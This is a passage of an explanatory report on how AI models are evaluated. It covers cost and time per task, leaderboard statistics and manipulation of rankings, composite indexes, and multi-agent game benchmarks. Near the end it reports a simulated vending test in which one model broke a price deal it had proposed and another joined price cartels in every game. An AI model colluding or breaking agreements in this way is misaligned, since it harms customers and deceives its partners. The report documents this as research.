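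Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so retries fixed more than nine in ten of its failures, compared with fewer than three in ten of Sol's. Comparing the models at one attempt therefore understates Astra's usefulness to a user who can check answers. The four-attempt score is misleading for a user who can't, because they won't know which of the four answers to use.

### Time per task

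Comparisons should account for time in the same way as cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra scores higher and is faster, so it is the better choice if price doesn't matter. A limit of one hour per task could make the gap in scores look even larger because many of Sol's runs would end unfinished, while a limit of several hours might hardly affect either model.

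These times come from simulations, so they should not depend on the load on OpenAI's servers. In an ordinary test, the same model can take longer on a busy day, and the load can also affect its score. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, requests sometimes time out, more often at high reasoning levels, and the foundation may then have to leave a level out.

Users can also pay for speed. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast at double the price, so the same model can appear at two points on a chart of cost and time with no change in ability. Running attempts in parallel can also save time at a higher cost. In the earlier example, running three attempts with A at once takes about as long as running one, but costs $3 instead of the average of $1.56 for running them one after another, because the user pays for all three even if the first would have been enough.

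Under a tight time limit, scores depend on the speed of the software as well as the quality of the reasoning. Part of Frieder's work was speeding up the model's text generation, which gave the agents more attempts in the same nine hours. That is useful engineering, but a higher score due to faster generation isn't evidence that the model has become smarter.

Speed comparisons can also confuse the effects of the harness and the model. OpenAI says Astra completes tasks on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website use, 1.9 times as fast as Sol does in OpenAI's current product. The comparison includes an update to OpenAI's harness, so it reflects the speedup customers can expect but doesn't isolate how much faster the model itself is.

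### What a price leaves out

ARC Prize calculates costs from the retail prices customers would pay, which anyone can check. But a company can change its prices overnight, which changes the cost of an identical run. Prices are also sometimes unknown. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that some costs are provisional estimates based on the prices of another model, Gemini 3 Pro. A published cost is easier to reuse if it includes the number of tokens and the date of the prices.

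Price per token is a poor guide to cost per task. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as Sol, but The Next Web reports that it costs only 75% more per task at maximum effort on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Astra must therefore use about 30% fewer tokens per task, weighted by price. Sol is still the better buy for that mix of tasks, because the two models score about the same on the index. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gives a cost of about $4 per task on the same index.

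Testers also can't infer from retail prices how much computing a company used, so spending the same amount on two models doesn't guarantee equal computing. A company may sell below cost to win customers or well above cost when it has no rivals, and outsiders rarely know how large a model is or what its training cost. For a claim about efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition of AGI, the amount of computing would matter more than the price.

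Human effort is even harder to price. ARC Prize's human testers earned about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, about 19 to 27 times what a tester earned. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to power a human brain during play would cost about 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, Astra costs about half a million times as much.

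Comparing the cost of the brain's energy with Astra's retail price is unfair, though, because the retail price includes hardware, staff and profit, while the 0.067 cents covers only the brain's energy. A fair comparison would use energy for both, but OpenAI hasn't published how much Astra used. Wages are more relevant to whether AI will replace people at work, but that ratio depends on the job, and few people earn a living by playing unfamiliar puzzle games at $12.78 each.

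### How scores rise with the test budget

A benchmark score shows how a model performs at only one level of spending. ARC Prize's leaderboard draws a line through each model's results at different effort levels, and these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. On the two older ARC tests, Opus 5 had already reached the flat part at high effort. Going from high to maximum effort left its ARC-AGI-1 score at 97.5% and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4%. At maximum effort, it even failed a couple of public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that it had solved at high effort.

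On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort and had not levelled off, so nobody knows how much higher it would have gone with more effort. With the adapter, the score was flat across effort settings. Astra mostly needed its memory to master these games, but if ARC Prize had tested only on the Standard harness, one might have concluded that it needed far more thinking time.

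A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless the tester has also tried spending more. A model that saturates a test only at great expense may cost more than any employer would pay for the same work. That would count against it under a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work, at least until prices fell, but not under one based on cognitive ability.

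Few outsiders can afford to measure such curves. At retail prices, ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs come to about $358,000, and one of them cost more than all 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and according to its notes, its leaderboard shows only systems below that amount. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the limit, so enforcing it would have ruled out the clearest evidence so far of how much a harness can change a score.

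## Studies of leaderboard rankings

Test results often reach the public as ranks. A leaderboard ranks models by a benchmark score, an average of several scores, or votes, and people take first place as a sign that a model is ahead of the others. First place is weaker evidence of AGI than a high score, because some model always comes first, however weak they all are. First place may not even show that the model is the best on the list.

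### Bradley-Terry ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote between two anonymous answers, therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. On Arena's Elo-style scale, a model with rating $R_i$ beats one with rating $R_j$ with probability

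$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Leaderboard ratings are the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The ratings also allow comparisons between models that were never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that rankings inferred from votes are reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests. The kind of prompt also has to stay the same, since a model that wins on coding prompts may lose on Korean ones. Finally, contests have to link every model to every other, either directly or through other models. If one group of models has never faced another, or has won every contest against it, it is impossible to tell from the votes how far apart the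 two groups are.

The predictions depend only on differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a record rating doesn't show how close a model is to human ability.

The ratings are also less precise than they look. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. For evenly matched models, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points in the win rate. One percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it falls to about six points.

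### Why the best of several ratings is too high

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model under different names and publishes only the highest rating. Different users judge each copy on different prompts, so the ratings scatter around the model's true rating, and the highest is almost certainly above it. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of one rating, the highest of ten is on average $1.54\sigma$ too high. The table gives this expected excess in rating points, assuming normally distributed errors and evenly matched opponents.

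| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

These numbers are small, but the best models from four leading companies were within 22 points of one another in March 2026, so chance differences of this size could change which company ranked first.

Companies normally test variants that differ, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the votes add a standard error of 11 points. The best of ten variants will then appear to be about 35 points above the average one. On average, 27 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and eight are luck. New votes on the chosen variant would average out the eight points of luck and leave the 27 points of real gain.

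### Private variants on Arena

Singh and colleagues found that companies had been doing this. They combined records of about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, and identified anonymous models that developers were testing before release. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, its 2025 family of models, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

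Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. This gave them a stake in the outcome, but it also let them test the leaderboard directly. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

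By the published error margins, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

The size of the advantage is less certain. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the simulation in the main text gives only about 50 points from testing twenty. If the variants' ratings follow a normal distribution, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. The estimated advantage therefore depends mostly on how much the simulated variants differ, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the real ones differed.

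Private testing also gives a company more of Arena's prompts to learn from. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training set. The copies answered ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and an AI judge compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The latter did no better on the MMLU exam, scoring 65.9% against the former's 66.5%.

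Arena can also distort the ranking by retiring models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they switched the prompts from one kind of task to another halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order of the others, because its old results still counted but came from a different mix of tasks.

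### Arena's reply and later rules

Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so it is a plausible gain from luck alone. The estimate leaves out gains from real differences between the variants. Arena considers those gains a benefit because it thinks a good leaderboard should help companies find their best model.

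Arena pointed out that the error margins for the identical copies overlapped, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from such noise. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a doubled win rate there doesn't prove that human voters would prefer the model twice as often.

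Arena also promised changes and has made some of them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 18, 2025, privately tested models have carried a "preliminary" tag until enough people vote on them after release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now lists retired models publicly, and its rating calculation corrects for differences in how often models appear.

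According to The Next Web, critics also accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model rather than the one it released. Another rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, addresses this complaint by requiring a company that offers a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

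Singh and colleagues' main recommendations were to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want to release.

The preliminary tag is a useful warning, but the inflation fades slowly if Arena pools new votes with the old ones. An excess of 13 points from 3,000 pre-release votes would still be about eight points after 2,000 new votes, and about one point after 27,000. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the excess immediately. Arena can do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

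### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a company tried, so they can't subtract the resulting inflation from its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant.

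The answer depends on how alike the variants are. On a fixed test, two nearly identical models get nearly the same questions right, so trying both hardly raises the best score. (On Arena, even identical copies get different ratings because they face different voters.) Variants that succeed and fail on different questions give the company more chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen therefore plot the largest number of variants at which the lead would still count as significant against the lowest correlation a reader is willing to assume between any two of them. If the curve passes through 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead remains significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the company tried.

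Choosing the correlation is hard because it depends on how the test scores are combined and what is treated as the random sample. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 when they averaged the two test scores. The average gives both tests equal weight, and the smaller test, with under a tenth of the questions, produced 91% of the average's random variation. When they treated whole subjects in the larger test as the random sample, instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Readers who make different but reasonable-sounding assumptions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same lead.

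The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. Even assuming that nobody had tested any hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support, so the number of hidden variants did not matter for most of the ranks they checked. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what their test required.

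With 395 models on the leaderboard, neighbours were bound to have close scores. If every gap were 0.17 standard errors, models about ten places apart would differ significantly, so the ranking could still separate good models from mediocre ones. It can't reliably show that one model is seventh and another is eighth.

The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors was one of the three exceptions. That lead could survive between 13 and 17 hidden variants under the two lower correlations that Yang and Chen considered, but only eight with a correlation of 0.56 and an allowance for errors in their other estimates. It would not have survived the 27 variants that Meta tested on Arena, though nothing suggests that this model's developer did the same. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56.

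The method covers only variants that a company fixed before it saw any results. It doesn't cover variants built in response to earlier scores, which is the problem of reused test sets. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards either ask each company how many variants it had and when it fixed them, with a record of the timing, or confirm the winner's score on new data.

### Voting, nomination and prompting as attacks

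Arena's rules allow private testing. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied what someone could do by cheating, and explained it using the theory of elections.

In the Borda count voting rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Earlier research showed that Bradley-Terry ratings in effect order models by their Borda count. The ratings therefore share its best-known weakness, that adding an irrelevant candidate can change who wins.

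Suppose that 51 voters prefer B to A and 49 prefer A to B, so B wins by 51 points to 49. Then someone nominates C. A's supporters rank C between A and B, and B's supporters rank it last. A's 49 supporters give A two points each and B none, while B's 51 supporters give B two points each and A one. A now wins by 149 points to 102, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Fleisig and colleagues tested several attacks on an archive of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They allowed an attacker to add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, or ten copies of a model.

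| Attack | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, calculated | Works out which answer to vote for in each contest to help the target most | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, simple rule | Votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that the target beats but its rivals struggle with | 15 places |
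| Strategic prompting | Asks only for things that the target is good at | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Enters the copies, then chooses the prompts | 45 places |

Strategic prompting is the hardest method to call cheating, because every voter can vote honestly. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the added prompts were all in Hungarian, and another rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts. Leaderboard operators might notice a surge in Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by whether they involved traits such as mathematics or creativity worked almost as well, raising models by up to 14 places.

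Strategic voting requires the attacker to know which models wrote the anonymous answers. For open-weight models, the attacker can calculate how likely each candidate model was to produce the exact text. This method identified the models with over 80% precision. For models available only through a company's servers, the attacker can compare the text with a fresh answer from each candidate, a method that was right roughly 40–50% of the time.

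Only nine models rose more than ten places in the combined attack, and most gains from nomination alone were between one and seven places. Models just below a cluster of closely rated models were the easiest to move, since a few rating points took them past many others. Models in second to fourth place, which matter most for a claim about the best model in the world, were harder to move.

The archive is also much smaller than Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes. The number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so adding 10,000 votes to the archive would correspond to adding about half a million to the main leaderboard. Gains of two or three places took under 2,000 votes in the archive, which would correspond to up to 100,000 on the live leaderboard. The researchers didn't attack the live site, for ethical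 reasons. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are about the size of the archive, so they are much easier to attack.

Each attack has a partial defence:

- To discourage strategic voting, a leaderboard can verify voters' identities, look for people whose votes always help the same model, and stop users from skipping contests until their target appears. Arena has removed the votes of users with statistically unusual patterns since September 2025.
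- Against strategic prompting, it can sort prompts into groups, such as languages, and give each group a fixed weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without making it count for more.
- Strategic nomination is harder if nobody can submit many similar models. Fleisig and colleagues also tried a "harmonic" version of the ratings, in which wins by low-ranked models count for less. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

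### How few votes can decide a rank

An attacker who could change existing votes would need far fewer of them. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimated how much each vote affects the ranking, changed the most influential ones, and recalculated the ratings. On 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models, reversing three votes or deleting five put a different model in first place.

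A few changes to the data could alter which model ranked first, mostly because the top two were almost tied. This can happen even when the ranking method is sound. Random changes had hardly any effect on the overall order. Under a stricter criterion, which required the lower-ranked model to end up clearly ahead after allowing for error, the researchers needed about 13 times as many changes on average. On some datasets, they couldn't meet this criterion within their limit of 5% of the data.

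On MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with questions and judges chosen by experts, changing the winner took 46 reversals out of 3,355 votes (1.4%), compared with less than 0.01% of votes on the Arena data. MT-Bench may have had a clearer winner, so this doesn't prove that expert judges make a ranking more robust.

The rankings changed most when the researchers deleted the most influential model and all its contests from the Arena data. Of the other models, 28 changed places, one of them by ten places, and the top ten changed considerably. This requires no attacker, since a leaderboard's operator makes a similar deletion whenever it retires a model completely and discards its results.

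### Composite indexes and GPT-6 Astra

An index that averages several benchmarks avoids the problems of voting, but its makers must choose and weight the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis changed both the benchmarks and their weights in its Intelligence Index just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which makes it possible to see how much these choices matter.

When Astra came out, it scored 61 on the index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On September 4, 2026, the day after Astra's limited release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index. It removed the science test GPQA Diamond, which the company considered saturated, added two tests of office work and document reading, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. In version 4.3, it adopted a harder edition of the command-line test Terminal-Bench and replaced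 a test of banking support with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a wider range of business tasks.

| Version of the index | Astra against Sol | Astra against Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before version 4.2 | Level | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 | 4 points ahead | Behind |
| 4.3 | 6 points ahead | Level |

Artificial Analysis already described Astra as tied for first place on a page dated September 9. Within a week, the model had gone from no better than its predecessor to joint leader.

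This doesn't show that the firm adjusted the index to suit OpenAI. The firm says it had been preparing version 5 for months and had held changes back to keep the index stable during major launches. Dropping a saturated test also makes statistical sense, because a test on which every leading model does well adds almost the same amount to each score and obscures differences on other tests. Astra's drop from 61 on the old index to 53 on version 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that it got worse. But "level with Sol" and "six points ahead of Sol" are both accurate reports of Astra's result, and a reader who sees only one will misjudge how much the comparison depends on the tests.

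The ranking also depends on how the index weights its tests. In version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 53. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra leads on Terminal-Bench by 59.1% to 52.0%, and the test counts for 10% of the index, which gives Astra about 0.7 points. If the two are exactly tied overall, Fable 5.1 must be about 0.8 points ahead on average across the other tests. Fable 5.1 would then rank first by 0.8 points if Terminal-Bench were left out, and Astra would rank first by about the same margin if Terminal-Bench's weight were doubled and the other weights reduced proportionally. The concept of general intelligence doesn't determine whether command-line work should count for 0%, 10% or 20%.

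Even the choice of grader can change a model's rank. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched several tests to a newer AI grader and updated another test. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. On version 4.3, a gain that size would move Claude Opus 5 from third place, with 51 points, to first, ahead of Astra and Fable 5.1.

The index has since changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which uses nine tests, and the firm's page on OpenAI's Astra now lists a score of 57. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also shows a separate Progress Index. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory, so it needs no weights set by hand, though somebody still has to choose the tests.

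### When a rank can be trusted

These studies suggest some checks that a reader or a leaderboard's operator can make before relying on a rank:

- The lead should be clearly larger than its error. Yang and Chen's audit gives good reason to treat neighbouring models as tied until someone has shown otherwise.
- The company should say how many variants it tested, or the rating should use only votes cast after it had chosen one. Arena's preliminary tag tells readers when to wait, but not how many variants there were.
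- The model on the leaderboard should be the one that people can use, which was the question that critics raised about Llama 4.
- The order should hold if the operator leaves out any one model or gives languages and subjects different weights. Fleisig and colleagues found that even the ordinary presence of one family of models could shift others by up to four places.
- If changing a few votes would reverse the order, the operator should collect more before announcing a winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues' method can also pick the contests that would reduce the uncertainty fastest.
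- On a composite index, the order should survive other reasonable choices of tests and weights. Astra's lead over Sol appeared in versions 4.2 and 4.3 but not in the one before, and its tie with Fable 5.1 appeared only in version 4.3.

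## Multi-agent games and open-ended environments

Arena's ratings have no maximum, but they depend on what voters like. Ratings from games between models have no maximum either, and the rules determine who wins. Some researchers therefore want to replace fixed tests, which saturate, with games. Others put models in simulated worlds with far more to do than any model has managed so far.

### Whether a contest has a ceiling

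A game such as chess gets harder as models improve, because their opponents improve too, whereas a mathematics test stays the same. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes games as a proving ground "where difficulty scales with the level of competition". Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, argues that a benchmark based on single-winner contests is unlikely to saturate, because a new model can always beat the current leader.

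The argument works for ratings but not for the quality of play. Two people who know tic-tac-toe well always draw, and a far more intelligent player couldn't beat either of them. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result against every opponent. Game theorists call this result the value of the game. Once both players use such strategies, neither can gain by becoming more intelligent, and the contest has saturated.

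How soon this happens depends on the game's ceiling, which is very low for tic-tac-toe and very high for chess. Murphy accepts that even a large social game could saturate if new models stopped getting better at it, because the leading models would then trade wins.

### Kaggle Game Arena

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf on a platform that Google DeepMind built with Kaggle.

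In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, half with each colour. A model received the position and move history as text, but no list of legal moves, and it lost if it proposed four illegal moves in one turn.

Each pair also played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, for a total of 900,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the platform dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice and had the players swap seats and cards the second time. Even so, the 95% interval for the win rate of the winner, GPT-5.2, ran from 40 to 54 big blinds (compulsory bets of fixed size) per 100 hands. An earlier contest had only about 3,800 hands per model. With that few hands, the margin of error would have been about 48 big blinds per 100 hands either way, more than the gap between first and sixth place.

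Werewolf is a game of persuasion for eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. One villager, the seer, can learn other players' roles, and another, the doctor, can protect someone at night. Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of test games, because the seer could reveal itself at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night. The researchers changed the rules to lower this to 57%, then ran 31,472 games. Their rating compares models in the same role, so a model doesn't gain from often being on the stronger side.

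| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Place in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |
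| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. For the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is 0.16. It is 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. These figures are imprecise with so few models, but all are below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks. One reason may be that Epoch AI's comparison covers a longer period, which inflates correlations.

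Gemini 3 Pro's losses at poker may come as much from a habit of caution as from a lack of ability. It played only 55% of its hands, while GPT-5.2 played 96%, and caution is a disadvantage in two-player poker. Even if habit is the cause, it would still be a problem for a user who needs the model to take calculated risks.

Google's models won two of the three games on a platform that Google helped to build, which is a reason to want outside checks. Outsiders can do these checks because the researchers published the software and the complete games. Google's models did not win at poker, which makes it less likely that the platform favours Gemini in general.

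### Agent Island

Murphy's game resembles the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds they talk in pairs, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then form a jury and choose a winner from the last two, so a player has to survive without making enemies of those who are voted out. In one published game, a player accused two others of coordinating because they had used nearly identical phrases. The group voted the accuser out, and one of the accused won.

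The scoring uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to larger groups. Each model $i$ has a strength $\lambda_i$, and its chance of winning a game is its share of the total strength at the table:

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

After 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 ranked first with a strength of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. Against six opponents of strength 1, GPT-5.5 should win 48% of games. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player picked at random would win one in seven.

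The formula gives a model the same strength regardless of who else is playing, but Murphy found evidence against this. In finals between models from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimate for Anthropic's models was 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. The labels hid which company made each finalist, so jurors may favor a familiar style of argument.

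Suppose two finalists are otherwise evenly matched, and two of the five jurors come from the same company as one of them. If each of those jurors is 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. A company could therefore improve its models' ratings by having more of them in the pool. The bias can't explain why GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2, since both are OpenAI models, but small gaps between different companies' models are unreliable.

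Comparing the winners of Agent Island and Game Arena would mix up the effect of the game with the effect of model release dates. GPT-5.5 is newer than anything in Game Arena, and Agent Island had Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. It is fairer to compare models that played in both. GPT-5.2 did well in each social game, coming third of eight in Werewolf and second of 49 in Agent Island. Gemini 3 Flash finished two places above Claude Opus 4.5 in Werewolf, but in Agent Island Opus 4.5 came tenth with a strength of 1.64 and Flash came 34th with 0.44. Their 95% intervals in Agent Island don't overlap. The two tests used different harnesses, which may account for part of the reversal. Still, success in one game did not reliably carry over to the other, even though both reward persuasion and surviving votes.

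### Games that nobody has played before

Models' training data includes a great deal about chess and poker. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on such familiar games by generating new two-player card games. Its program randomly combines betting rounds, auctions, hidden cards and special rules, then discards games that are too long or lopsided. In one game, each player holds three of eight cards and may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Kings count against their owner at the end. The models receive the rules and play single deals, once from each seat.

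Twelve models played over 40,000 matches on 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average advantage of 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.52 to 0.94), but the results of the next three models fall within that interval. One of them, GPT-5.4, dates from spring 2026, when frontier models still failed at ARC-AGI-3. Astra's enormous gain at unfamiliar puzzle games was hardly matched in these unfamiliar card games.

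A ceiling effect is part of the explanation. The researchers calculated perfect play for 27 of the games and had models play against it. Five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, which is indistinguishable from breaking even, while the three weakest lost 0.88. The 27 games can therefore identify weak models but no longer show which frontier model is best.

The program that generates the games can remedy this by making them more complicated. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips instead of 3.3. Some of that increase comes from higher stakes, and after adjusting for them, the gap grows by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.7. The top six models still overlapped on these games, so the added difficulty separated strong models from weak ones but did not settle the order of the top six.

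The ranking predicted results on new games well, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on ten new card games and 0.95 on six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. All the games came from the same program, and the models ranged from Astra down to Llama 3.3 70B, which was far behind the rest, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Game Arena. Rankings probably carry over between most games when models differ greatly in ability, but often don't when leading models are close together.

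### Pools, cycles, collusion and practice

A rating describes a model's results against a particular pool of opponents. In Game Arena's poker, Grok 4 won the third most money but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak players, especially GPT-5 mini, so it might have ranked lower in a stronger pool.

Weak opponents can distort a ranking in another way. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest with 944 agents from 76 teams. In its version of Werewolf, a few models broke the rules unusually often, and agents could rise in the ranking by surviving other players' errors. The organisers have released a fixed set of reliable opponents that anyone can use to rate a new agent. This makes ratings comparable over time, but it also brings back the ceiling, because the ratings can't distinguish between agents that beat every opponent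 in the set.

Strength can also be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of games. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although one side wins 70% of the games. Their tournament rankings then depend on which opponents they meet.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for such cycles in their Werewolf results and found none among the eight models. But random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each, so small tournaments can produce cycles by chance. Agent Island has only 999 games for 49 models, so an average pair met about 18 times, far too few to tell a real cycle from an accidental one.

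Players may also work together. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which three models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while its successor considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A model's profit in such a contest depends partly on whether its rivals join cartels. One player's misconduct may also change how the others behave, since cheating can spread between agents that see one another's work.

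A developer can train a model for a game without any leaked answers. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In Game Arena, the models nearly always chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers also started games from 20 other popular openings. The ranking barely changed, so it doesn't depend on one memorised opening, but the test doesn't measure how much chess a model had practised. Generated games make memorising a particular game useless, but anyone with a similar generator could train a model on thousands of such games.

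### Teams in a survival world

An open-ended environment has no fixed list of tasks and no highest possible score. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely for a very large but finite set of goals. Its test, ALEM, is a survival game in which a team of three explores, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

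Some tasks need cooperation. Two or three agents may have to act on the same target in the same step, or one agent may have to finish what another has started before time runs out. The program changes these requirements in every episode, so a team can't memorise them. The researchers score ordinary tasks and coordination separately, each as a percentage of the most a team could earn. On the hardest setting, with three copies of the same model per team, some of the results were:

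| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |

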